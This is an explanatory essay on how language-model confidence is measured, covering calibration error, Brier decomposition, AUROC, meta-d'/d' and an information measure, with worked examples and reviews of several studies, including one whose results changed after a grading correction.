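*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B is right 80% of the time, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones, so its confidence does separate them, although it is overconfident on average.

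| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.160 | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.074 | 1 |

As in an earlier example, Model B has the worse ECE but the more useful confidence, since checking its 60% answers would catch all of its errors. Model A is still the better choice for someone who can't check any answers, because it makes half as many errors.

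Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so accuracy limits it too. At 95% accuracy, even perfect separation gives a resolution of only 0.0475. In the earlier example of models that write only "95%" or "75%", AUROC is 0.65 at every accuracy, but resolution falls from 0.030 at 50% accuracy to 0.006 at 90%. A larger model can therefore have lower resolution simply because it makes fewer errors.

### What recalibration can repair

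Model B's calibration is easy to fix. A few dozen labelled answers would show that the answers it gives 95% confidence are right and those it gives 60% are wrong. Replacing 95% with 100% and 60% with 0% would bring both ECE and the Brier score to zero. This kind of replacement doesn't help Model A, which gives every answer the same confidence, because its right and wrong answers would still share a single number.

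The same holds for AUROC in general. A recalibration *g* is strictly increasing if it always turns a higher confidence into a higher number. For a right answer with confidence *s*<sub>1</sub> and a wrong answer with confidence *s*<sub>0</sub>,

$$s_1 > s_0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(s_1) > g(s_0)$$

AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores of right and wrong answers compare, so rescaling the scores without changing their order can't change it. Platt scaling therefore left the AUROCs of Shen's models unchanged, even though it removed most of the differences in their ECE. If a larger model is better only in calibration, a small model's developer can match it with a few hundred labels, but improving discrimination requires new information about which answers are wrong.

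Some common recalibration methods do not preserve the order of answers by confidence. A method that gives several confidence levels the same new value creates ties, which can change AUROC. Temperature scaling can also reorder answers when it is applied to the probabilities of several options. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of another 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top probability to 0.52 on the first question and to 0.69 on the second, which reverses the order of the two answers.

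Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in practice, because it doesn't show whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. This objection is fair for a user who sees a single answer marked "90%". It matters less for a developer who can recalibrate the confidence scores on similar questions. It also matters less when comparing models of different sizes, because a difference in calibration that a simple correction removes is weak evidence of better self-assessment.

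### How the mix of questions changes AUROC

AUROC depends on which questions are in the test. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example from vision research. The image is invisible in half the trials, so people guess and get 50% right, and obvious in the other half, so they get everything right. Their overall accuracy is 75%, the same as on a test in which every image is moderately hard to see.

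People can easily give low confidence to the invisible images and high confidence to the obvious ones. Two-thirds of their right answers then have high confidence, and the other third, which are lucky guesses, have the same low confidence as the wrong answers. This gives an AUROC of 0.83, even though people can't tell their lucky guesses from their unlucky ones.

Rahnev and Fleming found a smaller version of this effect in data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. The original experiment continually adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 71%. AUROC was 0.034 higher when calculated across all contrast levels than at each person's most common level, although task performance was about the same. The effect remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of trials.

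The same test can have a different mix of easy and impossible questions for language models of different sizes. Suppose a model knows some answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, always with high confidence when it knows and low confidence when it guesses.

| Share of answers the model knows | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.90 |
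| 90% | 92.5% | 0.99 |

The model's confidence identifies guesses equally well in every row, but AUROC rises because lucky guesses make up a smaller share of the right answers. This effect could partly explain the correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC that Plaut and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests. The effect should be weaker on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer.

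### Comparing confidence with the best possible

Psychologists have long faced the same problem when studying people, and they developed measures that adjust for ability on the task. These measures come from signal detection theory, which treats a choice between two options as a judgment about noisy evidence.

Suppose someone has to say whether each of many film reviews is positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that they call positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that they call positive. Their ability, called *d′*, is

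$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a *d′* of 1 − (−1) = 2. Judging the reviews is the type-1 task. Judging whether one's own answers are right is the type-2 task, and AUROC measures performance on it.

Ability on the first task limits performance on the second. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who answers at chance can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are lucky guesses. For someone who does better than chance, the theory gives the highest possible AUROC, assuming that the evidence for both kinds of review follows bell curves of equal width and that the person favors neither answer. This maximum is about 0.66 at a *d′* of 1 (69% accuracy), 0.80 at a *d′* of 2 (84%) and 0.90 at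 a *d′* of 3 (93%). AUROC can therefore rise a lot even if someone gets no better at using the evidence they have.

Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If someone has a *d′* of 2 but an AUROC of 0.66, their confidence ratings are about as informative as those of an ideal judge with a *d′* of 1, so their meta-*d′* is about 1. The ratio meta-*d′*/*d′* is then about 0.5, where 1 is ideal. This means that about half of the evidence behind their answers is lost when they rate their confidence.

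*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data. As tasks became easier, AUROC and meta-*d′* rose sharply, with standardized effects of 2.29 and 2.47 (0.8 usually counts as large). The ratio meta-*d′*/*d′* fell slightly, with an effect of −0.18, so it removes most of the influence of performance but overcorrects a little. If this also holds for language models, a larger and more accurate model would be at a slight disadvantage on the ratio, so a higher ratio would be fairly good evidence that it judges its answers better than a smaller model does.

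Some psychologists subtract *d′* from meta-*d′* instead of dividing by it, but *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that the difference depends on task performance much more than the ratio does. Neither measure corrects for mixed difficulty. In Rahnev and Fleming's data, including all contrast levels raised the ratio by 0.178.

### The case for using the ratio on AI

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that researchers should use this ratio for AI systems whenever they can. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from a sentence. Each model gave 10,000 or 20,000 answers per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

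The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence reflected only part of the evidence behind its answers. AUROC closely followed *d′* across the nine combinations of model and task, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly from task to task but the ratio did not, which suggests that AUROC mostly reflected how easy the tasks were for them. The two measures could also rank models differently. DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower ratio.

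That comparison changes both the model and the task. When the researchers compared models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly led to similar conclusions, because the models usually had similar ability. The ratio matters more when abilities differ widely, as they usually do between small and large models. The study provides little evidence about size, because the developers of GPT-5 and Mistral-Medium have not published parameter counts.

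The main objection is that most questions people ask a language model are not two-way choices. A model asked for the capital of Australia can give many different answers, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates to calculate *d′* from. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround for multiple-choice tests that turns each question into a choice between two options, but this also makes the test easier and changes what it measures.

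For open-ended questions, some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and use confidence to tell them apart. Cacioli explains that this fails because both *d′* and meta-*d′* then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. In Cacioli's data, the remaining differences in the ratio closely tracked whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.95). Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that relabelling answers in this way may break the theory's assumptions.

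### An information measure for open-ended questions

Cacioli had used the ratio in an earlier version of the study, but replaced it with a measure from information theory that needs no two-way choice:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The denominator is the entropy of correctness, which is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before its confidence is known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The result is 0 for Model A, whose confidence removes none of it, and 1 for Model B, whose confidence removes all of it.

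Dividing by entropy removes some of the influence of accuracy. In the example of models that write only "95%" or "75%", the information in confidence falls from 0.091 bits at 50% accuracy to 0.038 bits at 90%, but the normalized measure falls only from 0.091 to 0.082. The normalized measure is not a full substitute for meta-*d′*/*d′*, because it does not compare a model with an ideal judge of the same ability. For the model that knows some answers and guesses the rest, it rises from 0.33 when the model knows 20% of the answers to 0.57 when it knows half.

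Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 search queries from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, giving 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer and sorted the scores into eight bins. To correct for information that appears by chance, Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores 2,000 times and subtracted the average result.

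The table gives the results at a temperature of 1, with the figures from the study's previous version in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information measure, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information measure, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% (42.8%) | 0.300 (0.292) | 0.847 (0.839) | 0.145 (0.140) |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 56.0% (42.7%) | 0.206 (0.328) | 0.792 (0.855) | 0.085 (0.243) |
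| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% (54.3%) | 0.263 (0.276) | 0.833 (0.831) | 0.157 (0.192) |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 62.7% (60.0%) | 0.151 (0.143) | 0.760 (0.747) | 0.108 (0.108) |

The previous version reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence on TriviaQA, with a perfect inverse rank correlation of −1. After Cacioli corrected the grading, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and vanished on Natural Questions. With only four models, a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction arises by chance a third of the time, so the corrected results are hardly evidence of any relationship. Even the original result was weak evidence, since a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance one time in twelve.

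On TriviaQA, the Llama base model's confidence was nearly twice as informative as Gemma's. Cacioli writes that Gemma's confidence was the least informative on both tests, but in the corrected figures Mistral's was the least informative on Natural Questions. The information measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, a simpler measure, on both tests.

Some findings still held after the correction. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but hardly changed the information measure for three of the models. For the fourth, the Llama base model, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

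Cacioli also measured accuracy when each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the Llama base model, 24 for the Llama chat model and 17 for Gemma. The gains ranked the four models in the same order as the information measure did. But a more accurate model has less room to improve. As a share of the largest possible gain, the increases were 55% for the Llama base model, 59% for the Llama chat model and 47% for Gemma, which puts the chat model ahead of the base model.

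The four models in the study are about equally large, so it doesn't show an effect of size. They still differ considerably in how informative their confidence is, so a comparison of one small and one large model would need a big difference to be convincing.

### When the grader is wrong

The pattern disappeared because of an error in grading, not in measuring confidence. The original program accepted an answer if its spelling exactly or nearly matched a listed answer, so it often rejected right answers given in longer sentences. Some models wrote longer answers than others. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

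The corrected program also accepts any response that contains a listed answer. This raised agreement with the human graders from 76% to 86%. But in a later check, 18.4% of the answers it still rejected were right, and that rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

Grading errors change measured accuracy and calibration together. If a grader rejects a quarter of Model B's right answers at random, measured accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.28, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75, although the model's answers and confidence haven't changed.

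Grading errors can also make confidence look more informative than it is. If the grader mostly rejects long answers, and long answers tend to have lower token probabilities, low confidence will predict both the grader's mistakes and the model's. This may be why Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after the correction, while its measured accuracy rose by 13 points.

A comparison of model sizes can have the same error if larger models write longer or shorter answers than smaller ones. A poor grader could then make both accuracy and calibration appear to improve with size, and matching the models on their graded answers would not remove this effect. Checking a sample of each model's answers by hand would reveal the problem.

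### What to report

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so Chidambaram and Ge recommend first choosing a measure of overall predictive quality and then reporting the calibration error that is part of it. For the Brier score, that error is the squared calibration gap. They call the rest of the score the sharpness gap, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. The sharpness gap is 0.09 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

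One proposed diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with a band around the curve that is wider where the sharpness gap is larger. A second curve shows how often the model uses each confidence level, since good calibration at 30% hardly matters if the model almost never gives that confidence.

Chidambaram and Ge also warn against calculating the Brier score from only the confidence in the chosen answer, as most studies of language models do. A model that gives about 1% to each of 100 options and always picks a wrong one would score about 0.0001, which is almost perfect. Calculated over all the options, its score would be about 0.99, close to that of a model that spreads its probability evenly. Being predictably wrong, which made GPT2-XL look good earlier, therefore doesn't improve the full score. But the full score requires a probability for every possible answer, which evaluators rarely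 have for open-ended questions.

Comparing models by ECE is also difficult because some models give high confidence more often than others. Suppose two models give every answer either 95% or 60% confidence, and both are right 80% of the time at 95% and 60% of the time at 60%. If one gives 95% confidence to four-fifths of its answers, its ECE is 0.12. If the other does so for only a fifth, its ECE is 0.03. Each confidence level is equally reliable from either model, but the more accurate model has four times the ECE because it is highly confident more often.

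*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes the conditional kernel calibration error, which is less sensitive to this. It estimates how the actual frequency of outcomes depends on the model's probabilities, then measures how far that relationship is from perfect calibration. The method needs no bins because each estimate also uses data from predictions with similar probabilities.

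In a simulation, the researchers kept the relationship between a model's probabilities and the outcomes fixed and changed only which inputs the model received. ECE varied widely, while the new measure stayed nearly constant. In a test on four image classifiers, the new measure ranked them correctly in 700 of 1,000 samples of 500 images each.

The new measure can also reverse the ranking that ECE gives two models. On ImageNet, a Vision Transformer with 85.1% accuracy had a higher ECE than a ResNet with 80.4% accuracy (0.389 against 0.316) but a lower error on the new measure (0.044 against 0.061). This ECE covers the probabilities of all 1,000 categories, and Moskvichev and Sejdinovic caution that binning can't estimate it accurately with so many. They did not test language models. Their measure also gives a perfect score to a classifier that assigns every category the same probability, so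 it must still be paired with a measure of discrimination.

Developers of leading models could provide much of the missing evidence about scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They propose adding a calibration score beside the main result in every benchmark table, though ECE alone would tend to favor the more accurate models. Publishing the confidence and grade of each answer would let other researchers calculate AUROC, recalibrate the models and compare them on questions of equal difficulty.
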